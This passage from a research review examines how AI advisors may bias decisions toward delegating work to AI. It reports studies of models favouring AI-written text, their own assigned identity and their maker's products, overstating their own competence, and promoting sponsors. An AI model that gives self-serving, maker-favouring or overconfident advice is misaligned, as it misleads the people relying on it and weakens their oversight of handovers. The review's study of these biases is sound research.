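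The preference for humans disappeared when the human had no stated expertise. Bajaj and Tiganj also told the models that one person and one language model disagreed. Models that then changed their answers usually moved toward the person if the person was an expert, but toward the language model if the person was a friend. So the models seem to respond more to how competent a source sounds than to whether it is human. The head of the freight company might get different advice on hiring if she says her safety manager of twenty years picks the drivers than if she says someone in the office does.

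### Whether AI options are simply good

One objection is that AI has grown quickly, pays well and does many tasks better than people. If so, an advisor that favours AI is accurate, and a test that scores this as bias would penalise good advice.

The objection is enough to explain why AI appears in so many lists, and could explain the trust ratings and the views on hiring, because none of these has a known right answer. It can't explain bets on an algorithm whose record was visibly worse, but newer models rarely make such bets. It explains part of the salary result if AI specialists earn more than the official figures suggest, but the whole effect of the title would be justified only if the model had evidence of a true premium near 10%.

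The degree counts are the strongest evidence against the objection. AI programmes may well be growing, but the models still overestimated the number of graduates. If they did so because they were projecting the AI boom of 2026 back onto earlier years, the error should have been largest for 2022, the earliest year in the data. It was largest for 2024, although the estimates for single years are too imprecise to rule this explanation out.

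### Where the tendency comes from

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that models learn from their training text to associate AI with growth and innovation. As further possible causes, they add that developers tell models they are AI assistants, that people may reward ambitious-sounding answers during training, and that text written by models ends up in the training data of later ones. Bo and colleagues suggest that training in tool use could be a cause, since it teaches models to rely on other programs such as search engines. They also think that training text now reflects more favourable public attitudes to AI. Neither team tested these explanations.

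Training in tool use is unlikely to be the main cause, because newer models have had much more of it than those of 2024, yet they bet on algorithms less. However, the newer models may be so good at reading the records that a remaining preference for algorithms rarely changes the bet. The training text fits better with the rise in stated trust. Guey and colleagues found the same preference for AI-assisted hiring in all 12 languages, which suggests a cause that the models share, such as overlapping training data or similar training methods.

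Models may also favour whatever sounds modern. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona. The researchers gave seven models choices between opposing business strategies in 15,000 simulations. The models usually chose the same fashionable strategy, even when the researchers reworded the question. The researchers think models learn the good or bad associations of business terms from their training text. The models Guey and colleagues tested also preferred remote work and the four-day week, which fits this explanation.

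An AI advisor that prefers fashionable ideas does not necessarily favour full delegation. One of the choices was whether to use technology to automate workers' jobs or to augment workers, which means helping them do the work. According to Rogelberg, the models treated augmentation as the progressive option. An advisor with this leaning would tell the head of the freight company to buy AI systems and keep people involved, which would be good advice for hiring drivers but bad advice for setting prices.

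Literature searches found only one 2026 paper on the origin of the tendency, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*. Repeating the title swap on open models could narrow down the causes, because some developers release both the finished model and the version from before training on human approval. If the AI title raised salaries by about 10% in both versions, the cause would probably be the original training text. If the effect were much larger in the finished model, later training would be adding to it.

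### From career advice to delegation

Most of what Trabelsi and colleagues measured concerns AI as a field to study, work or invest in, and taking a job in AI doesn't involve handing decisions to an AI system. Their results are relevant to delegation only if models that overstate the salary of an AI job also overstate the benefits of letting an AI system make decisions. Mouchel and colleagues found optimistic estimates of time savings, which suggests that this could happen, but saving time on a task is different from deciding without human approval.

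Suppose the effect did carry over at about the same size. The head of the freight company asks how much an AI system for hiring drivers would save, counting the cost of any bad hires. The correct answer is $200,000 a year, but the advisor says $220,000 because the system is described as AI. If the system costs $210,000 a year, she will buy it and lose $10,000 a year. The error won't change her decision if the system costs $150,000, because she should buy it anyway, or if it costs $300,000, because that is more than even the inflated estimate.

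A bias of this size therefore changes only close decisions. But Kulveit and colleagues describe delegation as many small handovers rather than one large choice, and as AI systems get cheaper and better, one task after another will become a close decision. The bias would then lead companies to hand over each task somewhat earlier than they should.

Advice that favours AI over human alternatives affects decisions only if people act on it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but donations did not differ between the groups. By contrast, Guey and colleagues cite an experiment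 by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) in which people saw racially biased hiring recommendations from an AI and chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

The tasks may explain the difference. People often have their own views about giving to charity, but they know little about a job applicant they have never met. A manager assessing an unfamiliar AI system is probably more like the people choosing between applicants, particularly if the advisor's estimate of the savings is the only one she has.

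## Favouring its own output, its own identity and its own maker

An advisor that treats AI and people evenly may still favour one AI system over another. Suppose the head of the freight company has three proposals for choosing drivers. Her safety manager has written a memo asking to keep approving every hire. One vendor offers a system built on the same model as her advisor, and another offers one built on a competitor's model. Both vendors used chatbots to write their proposals.

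An AI advisor shows self-preference when it favours its own output, its own identity or its maker's products. It might prefer a proposal written by its own model, or prefer both vendors' proposals to the memo because they read like AI writing. It might favour a system that shares its name, even if that name was assigned to it by someone else. It might also favour anything its maker sells, including cloud storage with no language model in it. A preference for AI writing would hurt the safety manager, while a preference for a name or a maker would mainly affect which vendor wins.

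### A taste for AI-written text

Researchers began to study self-preference because they were using language models to grade other models' answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) distinguished self-preference from self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text. The paper pointed out that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it. It may favour a certain style and also write in that style.

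A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that much of the self-preference of capable models was justified for this reason. But capable models favoured their own wrong answers more strongly than weaker models favoured theirs. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared models with others of similar ability. About 99% of the measured self-preference disappeared on a set of maths problems, but much of it remained on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models. Eight favoured their own text, nine favoured other models' text and three did neither.

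The evidence for a general preference for AI writing is stronger. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) took human-written descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write new ones. For the products, the models worked from a list of features extracted from the human description, so both versions used the same facts. The same five models then recommended one of the two descriptions of each item, after seeing them in both orders. Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, did the same task without knowing who had written what.

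| Item | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-4's text | Models choosing GPT-3.5's text | People choosing GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues also tested people, because AI descriptions might be clearer, in which case people should prefer them too. They therefore count only the gap between the models' preference and people's as bias. That gap was 53 points for GPT-4's product descriptions, and there was none for GPT-3.5's film summaries. They call the human test preliminary because it used a few hired assistants and no real shoppers.

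No choice in this experiment was a mistake, because both descriptions were of the same item. The preference for the AI-written description does harm when that description belongs to the worse product.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the same data to test whether each model particularly favoured its own writing. After allowing for each writer's popularity with all the models and each model's general preference for AI text, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). A five-point preference would almost certainly have shown up in the data. But all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time. Żatuchin cites a possible reason from Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher scores to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

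A vendor can therefore use almost any good chatbot to write a pitch that appeals to every advisor, at least if newer models have the same preferences as these five, which all date from 2024 or earlier. The result may also not hold for every kind of text. Xu, Li and Jiang report in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) that models do favour their own writing when they screen job applicants, though to different degrees.

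Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that nobody had told the models who wrote each text, so they may have responded to style rather than authorship. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that product descriptions and abstracts are typically written by experts. That makes poor human writing a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the models responded to style or authorship.

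Experiments with labels do separate them, and they show a bias against text labelled as AI-written. In *The human-authorship halo*, models judging imitations of literary styles chose the AI's version 34.3 points more often when it was labelled as human than when it was labelled correctly. For human judges the difference was 13.7 points. Models seem to like AI prose but rate it lower once they learn that an AI wrote it. If the head of the freight company tells her advisor who wrote each proposal, she may offset some of its preference for the vendors' prose, or she may make it favour the memo too much.

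### Favouring whatever it is told it is

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models. In the basic task, a model read a list of good words, such as "love", and bad words, such as "war", and wrote one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o answered in its own favour on 98% of the words when the other name was Gemini. Through the API, the connection that programmers use, the figure was 53%, no different from chance.

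The website appears to send the model a hidden opening instruction identifying it as ChatGPT, and the API does not. Without such an instruction, some models misidentified themselves. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0.

When Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o through the API that it was ChatGPT, it favoured GPT over Gemini on 94% of the words. When they told it that it was Gemini, it favoured GPT on 0.2%. It also favoured OpenAI over Google on 98% of the words when told it was ChatGPT, and on 10% when told it was Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't always switch completely. When told that it was ChatGPT, it split the words about evenly between the two names.

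The researchers then asked both models for advice in three invented situations, without telling them the situations were invented. An executive wanted an opinion on a marketing candidate who had praised one model and dismissed its rival. Another executive was considering security software built on one of the models. A hospital asked how safe it would be to use a medical chatbot in treatment decisions. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the advisor gave a significantly higher score to the candidate or product that matched its assigned identity. Most differences were under a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

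The hospital case shows how to separate identity from other reasons for a preference. Told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the GPT-powered chatbot 0.15 points safer than the Gemini-powered one. Told that it was Gemini, it rated the Gemini-powered one 0.55 points safer. If the two identities pull equally hard, then

effect of identity = (0.15 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.35.

The other 0.20 is a preference for the Gemini-powered chatbot under either name. A test that used only the true identity would have measured a bias of 0.15 and missed more than half of the effect.

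Only the identity changed between these conditions, so the statement about identity caused the change. A developer can create this preference by telling a model its name, without training it to praise the company. An existing preference can't explain the result, because the models also favoured "Kingo", a model the researchers had invented, when told that they were Kingo. Mentioning a name isn't enough, because the instruction "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for ChatGPT and often strengthened the preference for its rival.

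It is less clear whether the model is playing a role. Lehr and colleagues think it isn't, because an instruction to be neutral and unbiased hardly helped. In the advice scenarios, the answers favoured the matching option 65.6% of the time without that instruction and 64.9% with it. But a model could play the part of ChatGPT and also be bad at following an instruction to be unbiased, so this result doesn't rule out role-playing, and the principal gets biased advice either way.

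These results also cast doubt on tests run only through an API. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) compared shopping advice from chatbots with advice from the matching APIs. The web domains in the answers overlapped by only 12% for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini.

A later experiment found no effect of names. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) swapped the labels on plans for defending computer networks, so that Claude, for example, graded a plan by ChatGPT that carried Claude's name. On average, models changed their scores by 0.0 when a plan carried their own name. This could mean the bias disappears when a model has a detailed plan to assess. But if the models couldn't identify their own names, the test could not have detected the bias.

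### Favouring the maker's products

A check in an appendix to *LLM Whisperer* (2024) found no bias in models toward their parent companies' products, but a more recent audit found one. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank the companies' AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with the products' benchmark scores. Models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, and OpenAI's models did this most.

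All three companies' models favoured their own side. Faulty benchmarks are unlikely to explain this fully, because a benchmark that underrates one of the three companies must overrate another.

An average gain of 0.2 positions is equivalent to a model moving its maker up one place in one ranking out of five. Suppose 1,000 principals each buy whatever their advisor ranks first. The model would move its maker up in 200 of those rankings, but the purchase changes only if the maker goes from second place to first. If that happens in half of those 200 rankings, 100 principals buy a different product. Each probably loses little, since the top products are often close in quality, but the maker gains 100 customers. The bias is therefore big enough to matter for competition between AI companies, but it would rarely be the main reason for a bad purchase.

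The effect can be much larger when nobody asks for a comparison. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write software for 20 tasks, such as passing messages between programs, that services from several companies could handle. Ten of the models had ties to a company selling such services. Six of these chose their affiliated company's services significantly more often than the three unaffiliated models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When models built whole projects as agents, the gap reached 39.2 points. In the strongest case, a model that used its affiliated company's service in the first file did so about 90% of the time in later files that did not need it.

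Much of this preference can come from the product around the model. *The Quiet Bundling* tested Claude Opus 4.6 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on tasks that required calling an AI model. Even when the prompt described OpenAI's toolkit as better, the model chose Anthropic's 88% of the time. Through the API, without the tool's built-in instructions, it did so 16% of the time. In one case its written reasoning cited Claude Code's description of how to work with Anthropic's toolkit. OpenAI's Codex also nearly always chose its own maker's toolkit by default, but mostly switched when told the other was better.

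An advisor may also be too gentle about its maker's failings, which matters if the head of the freight company asks whether a scandal should make her change providers. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. A model would score 1 if it were entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to the others. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear effect, so Google's models seem to promote their maker's products without defending its reputation. At each of the four companies whose models showed an effect, the newest model was the least partial. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had intended the bias.

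### From self-preference to endorsing delegation

An advisor can prefer its maker's product without preferring AI over people. *The Quiet Bundling* also had Claude and Codex choose a judge for matters such as contract arbitration and the certification of elections. Left to choose freely, both almost always appointed their own model. The task was to appoint a model, so the result doesn't show that they would choose an AI over a person. In *DecisionBench* (2026), AI agents likewise passed parts of their work only to other models. GPT-5.5 chose models from its own maker 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, Anthropic's models were neutral, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its maker's models less often than chance.

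*The Quiet Bundling* had the two agents grade code with randomly assigned author labels. Neither agent graded code labelled as its own company's meaningfully higher than code labelled as its rival's, and both graded code labelled as human at least as high.

Self-preference could still lead to more delegation if the advisor is assessing a system that runs on its own model. In the experiment by Lehr and colleagues, a hospital asked how safe a chatbot was, and a higher rating makes a hospital more likely to use it at all. But the same bias could lower the rating of a competitor's chatbot and discourage its use. The net effect depends on how often principals ask an advisor about its own maker's systems. Lehr and colleagues also suggest that future models might have a bias toward their own operation, which would be more directly linked to delegation, but they didn't test for it.

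To find out whether self-preference takes decisions away from people or only moves business between vendors, researchers could ask an advisor who should approve driver hires: the safety manager, a system built on model A or a system built on model B, all with equally good records. They would tell the advisor that it is model A, model B or a fictional model that neither vendor uses. Suppose that under the fictional identity it picks the manager in 50 of 100 runs and each system in 25. If it picks the manager 50 times, A 40 times and B 10 times when told that it is A, self-preference has only moved business between vendors. If it picks the manager 40 times, A 40 times and B 20 times, self-preference has also taken ten decisions away from the manager. The researchers should repeat the test in the chat products that people use.

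A preference for AI writing could lead an advisor to favour delegation even if it has no loyalty to any model, because AI vendors may be more likely than a safety manager to have a chatbot write their case. This preference needs a different test. Testers could have a person and a chatbot each write both the case for keeping the manager and the case for automating, using the same facts. If the advisor sides with whichever case the chatbot wrote, the manager could remove the disadvantage by having a chatbot rewrite the memo. If it sides with automation regardless of who wrote each case, the preference for AI writing is not the cause.

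## Judging whether it is competent to take over a task

One of the two vendors offering to choose drivers for the freight company built its system on the same model as the company's AI advisor. If the head of the company asks whether that system can hire without human approval, the advisor has to forecast how well its own model would do the job. The advisor can misjudge this even if it has no loyalty to the model and isn't trying to please her.

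Researchers already ask AI this kind of question in bulk. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), a language model rated tasks from different occupations by the share of working time, from 0 to 100%, that a current AI agent could take over.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its predicted chances of success match its results, so it completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. It is overconfident if its predicted success rate is higher than its actual one, and the difference is the size of its overconfidence. Discrimination is a model's ability to tell the tasks it can do from those it can't.

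A model can have good calibration or good discrimination without the other. Suppose it can do 60 of 100 tasks. If it gives every task a 60% chance of success, its estimates are well calibrated but don't help in choosing which tasks to hand over. If it gives the 60 tasks it can do a 95% chance and the other 40 an 85% chance, it discriminates perfectly, but it predicts 91 successes and is overconfident by 31 percentage points.

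Researchers measure discrimination by how often a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found that a model greatly overestimated how many problems it could solve but was better at judging which ones. In August 2026 they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model gave these an average chance of 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (10.3%). Its ratings still helped distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't, with a discrimination score of 0.71.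 It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

The model probably widened the gap by picking the problems that looked most solvable, because a selection made that way will include many problems whose difficulty it has underestimated. An advisor that lists which of a company's jobs AI could take over chooses the same way, so its list is likely to be too optimistic.

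### Contracts with a penalty for failure

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether overconfidence leads to bad decisions. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them try. They warned the models in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Every model was still overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose among the Claude models, but not among the GPT or Llama models.

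In a second experiment, each model worked as a contractor. It received nine programming tasks one after another and could accept or decline each. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The researchers arranged the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one, and ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every task would earn nothing on average, while one that perfectly predicted which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per task offered.

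The models saw the result of each contract they accepted, and their prompt included an instruction to learn from their failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and kept earning about nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which ones they could complete. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%.

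Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices followed from their forecasts. They mostly did: each model fairly consistently accepted contracts when its stated chance of success was above a certain cut-off and declined them when it was below. The researchers conclude that the choices were approximately rational and that inflated forecasts caused the poor results. The test was lenient, since they inferred each model's cut-off from its choices. Still, the result shows how an advisor could give a bad recommendation in good faith by reasoning soundly from an inaccurate forecast.

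The third experiment used 499 software repair tasks. Each model could take up to 70 actions per task and gave a new forecast after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did not forecast better than the others.

### When overconfidence changes a decision

Suppose a task earns 1 if the AI system succeeds and costs 3 if it fails. If p is the chance of success, then

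average gain = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3.

The expected gain is positive only if p, the chance of success, is above 75%. An advisor that believes p is 80% expects a gain of 0.2 per task and recommends accepting. If p is actually 60%, the principal loses 0.6 per task on average.

The same 20-point error does no harm if the true chance is 40%, because the advisor believes 60% and still declines. It does no harm at 78% either, because accepting is the right decision anyway. It leads to a bad decision only when the true chance is between 55% and 75%.

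The minimum chance of success that justifies automating a task is the loss from a failure divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a success. For pricing loads, the loss from a failure is small, so the minimum is low and even an overconfident advisor will often be right to recommend automation. For hiring drivers, the loss from a bad choice might be 19 times the gain from a good one, so the minimum is 95%. An advisor that estimates the chance of success in the high nineties for almost every task would still recommend automation.

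If the company knows that its advisor overstates the chances of success by about 20 points, it can subtract 20. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because the company can't find out which tasks the system will fail by subtracting.

### Forecasting the success of a copy

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the freight company's situation. It tested three models on 100 difficult tasks. In each task, one AI agent tried to fix a software problem, and a second agent built on the same model forecast whether the first would succeed. After reading the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted an average success rate of 73%, when the actual rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. Before the work began, Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%.

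Self-preference can't explain this overconfidence, because GPT and Gemini were both overconfident about every model's work. GPT rated its own work 23 points higher than other models' work, but Gemini rated GPT's work 19 points higher than its own. A second opinion from a competitor's model would also have helped little. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

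The forecasts fell during the work, whereas the Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment grew more confident. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average 17% chance of success, below its actual success rate. But its forecasts fell by an average of 46 points on tasks that succeeded and only 38 on tasks that failed, so a falling forecast was a poor guide to when to stop. The reason for the opposite trends is unclear, because the two studies used different models and tasks and differed in whether the forecaster was doing the work or watching it.

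It is also uncertain whether a model has any inside knowledge of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's, and that an outside model given the same record did better. But *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) found that gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, forecast its own success on reasoning problems better than other models could. The head of the freight company would be unwise to rely on such self-knowledge. She should give her advisor the hiring system's past results if she can get them, especially since newer models mostly follow a track record when choosing between a person and an algorithm.

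### Models released since mid-2026

Claude models seem to have continued to become less overconfident, at least about finished work. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured the average gap between models' stated confidence in their answers and their accuracy. It was about 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 5 for the one person who took the test.

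In *AgentTime* (2026), models estimated how well their finished programs would score on hidden tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both overrated their work by an average of 20 points. Of their successors, GPT-5.6 Sol still overrated its work, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s when the real one was below 50, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work by more than 10 points. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a similar difference between models when they answered questions. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident but right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5's confidence was close to its accuracy, or slightly too high when the evidence was buried.

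A company can't assume that each developer's models will keep these tendencies. In *NIBench* (2026), models judged whether brain-imaging data supported various claims. Claude Opus 5.5 was too certain 18 times and too cautious 11 times, while GPT-6 Astra was too certain 7 times and too cautious 22 times. The models were judging evidence, not their own abilities, but if a model were also too cautious about its own abilities, it could advise a principal to keep work that she would do better to delegate.

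The head of the freight company needs a forecast before she hands anything over, and recent results for such forecasts are less encouraging. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to forecast their success on computer tasks carried out by typing commands. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, was overconfident by 13 to 15 points, and two small models by 22 to 41. Every model lowered its forecasts on the harder of two sets of tasks, but by less than its success rate fell. Together with the 51-point gap on open conjectures, this suggests that overconfidence is worst for tasks near the limit of what a model can do. Those are also the tasks that managers are most likely to be unsure about delegating.

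### Training models to know their limits

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to choose between solving a problem themselves and passing it to a stronger model. They had each model try every problem five times to find out which ones it could solve. The most successful method was reinforcement learning, in which the model received a reward of +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one.

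Before training, two of the models chose to solve all 722 programming problems themselves, though one succeeded on only 56% of single attempts and the other on 68%. After training on mathematics or science alone, they attempted between 83% and 92% of the problems and chose more accurately which ones to attempt. Their ability to solve problems did not decline, whereas models that learned to copy the correct choice kept only about a third of their mathematical ability on average.

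One result shows why a company should not judge an advisor only by how often it recommends AI. A model trained on examples with written explanations chose to solve 82.4% of maths problems itself, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But it chose correctly only 79.0% of the time, so it would have done better by attempting every problem. The model trained by reinforcement learning chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

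Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent's stated confidence directly. At each step of a task the agent gave a chance of eventual success, c, and received a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y was 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Honest forecasts earn the most on average. If the true chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.76 on average and stating 80% earns 0.72. In a small model doing simulated household tasks, training with variants of this reward cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing success. The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and found it harder to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. For a decision about delegation, knowing which tasks it would fail is the more useful skill.

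Both methods need many tasks with known outcomes. Programming and mathematics supply them, but the freight company hires forty drivers a year and may wait years to learn whether a choice was bad. The transfer from mathematics to programming is encouraging, though answers in both are easy to check.

A principal can also ask a model better questions without retraining it. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models rate their work on 38 kinds of task. The models' ratings of the effort a task took, or of their ability to do it, usually predicted failure better than their confidence did. In another test, models could decline hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 28% correctly when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 35% if it first considered its confidence and 39% if it first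 considered the effort required. Gemini 3 Flash barely improved, because it rarely declined.

Kaddour and colleagues told the second agent to look for bugs before forecasting, which reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. With GPT, this lowered the forecasts for good and bad work about equally, so adjusting its ordinary forecasts to match past results worked better. With Claude and Gemini, it lowered the forecasts more for work that failed, though the differences could be due to chance. The head of the freight company could likewise ask her advisor how the hiring system would fail before asking how likely it is to succeed.

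### What a forecast of success leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of success would not be enough to decide whether to delegate. Each task in these tests stands alone, so a model that fails one contract can decline the next, and people don't forget how to do the work in the meantime. But a company that delegates hiring may find it harder to take the job back.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that people who stop doing routine work may lose the ability to do it or judge it. The freight company's safety manager would then be poorly prepared for the difficult cases the system passes back. They also expect people who oversee AI to start accepting its suggestions without scrutiny, so someone can remain responsible for a decision without really controlling it. They suggest sometimes giving people work that AI could do, to keep their skills up.

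Pressure for productivity can make a handover harder to reverse. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, says organisations under such pressure keep delegating more, and recommends that teams be able to return work to people without friction or stigma. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) lists conditions that should rule out an AI agent whatever its other merits, including outcomes nobody can verify and actions that are irreversible or high-stakes. Hiring drivers may meet both of these conditions.

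These costs can outweigh the gains from delegating even when the forecast of success is correct. Suppose a good hire earns 1, a bad one costs 3, and the system chooses well 85% of the time, as forecast. The average gain is 0.4 per hire, or 16 a year for forty drivers. If the company has to take hiring back after a year, and rebuilding the lost skills costs 20, it ends up 4 worse off. If there is only a 50% chance that it will have to, it comes out 6 ahead on average. The advisor therefore has to estimate the chance and cost of reversal as well as the chance of success. Researchers could test this by changing the contract experiment so that accepting some contracts makes later ones expensive to decline.

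## Incentives to make users rely on AI more

A handover to AI that is hard to reverse is a disadvantage to the principal, but it can be profitable for the company behind her advisor. That company has a conflict of interest if it gains from advice that does not serve her best. It might deliberately tell the advisor to promote something that benefits the company. The advisor might also learn to encourage reliance without anyone intending it, because people approved of such answers during training.

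### How each source of revenue rewards reliance

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists the company's sources of income as advertising, consumer subscriptions, business products, and pay-by-use access for developers. Each gives a provider a somewhat different reason to want users to rely on AI more.

A subscription brings in the same fee whether the head of the freight company asks one question a month or a thousand, and the provider pays for the computing power behind every answer. The most profitable subscriber therefore uses the advisor little but would never cancel. This gives the provider more reason to make the advisor hard to leave, for example by holding years of the freight company's records, than to encourage heavy use.

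A provider paid by use earns more from decisions that are made often. Suppose it earns two cents each time its system quotes a price. At 3,000 quotes a day, automatic pricing brings in $60 a day, or about $22,000 a year. Automatic hiring, at $5 per driver, would bring in only $200 a year from the company's forty hires. The provider therefore has a reason to favour automating pricing, which she should probably do anyway, and almost no reason to favour automating hiring. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said that businesses account for roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue and described a shift toward payment by use.

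Agents that replace staff change this calculation, because a vendor can price them against a salary. If the safety manager's work on hiring costs the company $30,000 a year, a vendor could ask $15,000 for an agent that takes it over. The provider then has a strong interest in this handover, even though the evidence is against it. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, had already reached over $2.5 billion in annualized revenue by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. But programmers use Claude Code themselves, so the figure shows demand for agents but is weak evidence of how many staff they replace.

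Advertisers pay for attention and purchases, so a provider funded by advertising gains when people consult its chatbot about more of their decisions, especially what to buy, even if they still make those decisions themselves.

### Advertising in chatbots at the end of 2026

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, to adults in the United States on the free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription. By the end of August, the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, they were available in 89 countries by October 21, and over 100,000 advertisers had used them. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes picture ads, introduced that month, that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

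Google is moving the same way. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October Google extended ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions. In December, Google DeepMind was looking for an engineering director to build ads for its Gemini chatbot. The system would use several messages from a conversation to choose an ad, according to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026).

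OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It labels the ads and shows them separately from the answer. It chooses them based on the conversation's topic and, depending on the user's settings, past chats. Most campaigns now bid for clicks or outcomes such as a sale.

The more expensive plans and the business plans have no ads, so the head of the freight company would probably not see any. The owner of a three-truck firm who uses the free tier might ask whether to automate hiring and see an ad for hiring software under the answer. If OpenAI keeps its promise, the ad can influence him only as an ad beside a newspaper article would, but OpenAI still earns more if he asks more questions. Free users can turn ads off, but then they get fewer messages a day.

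### Models told to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what happens without this separation, when the model that gives the advice also does the promoting. They drew on a philosophical account of cooperative conversation and on US rules about deceptive advertising to identify seven conflicts. A model could:

- recommend a dearer sponsored product over an equally good cheaper one;
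- interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsored alternative;
- describe the sponsored product in more flattering terms;
- leave out that the product is sponsored;
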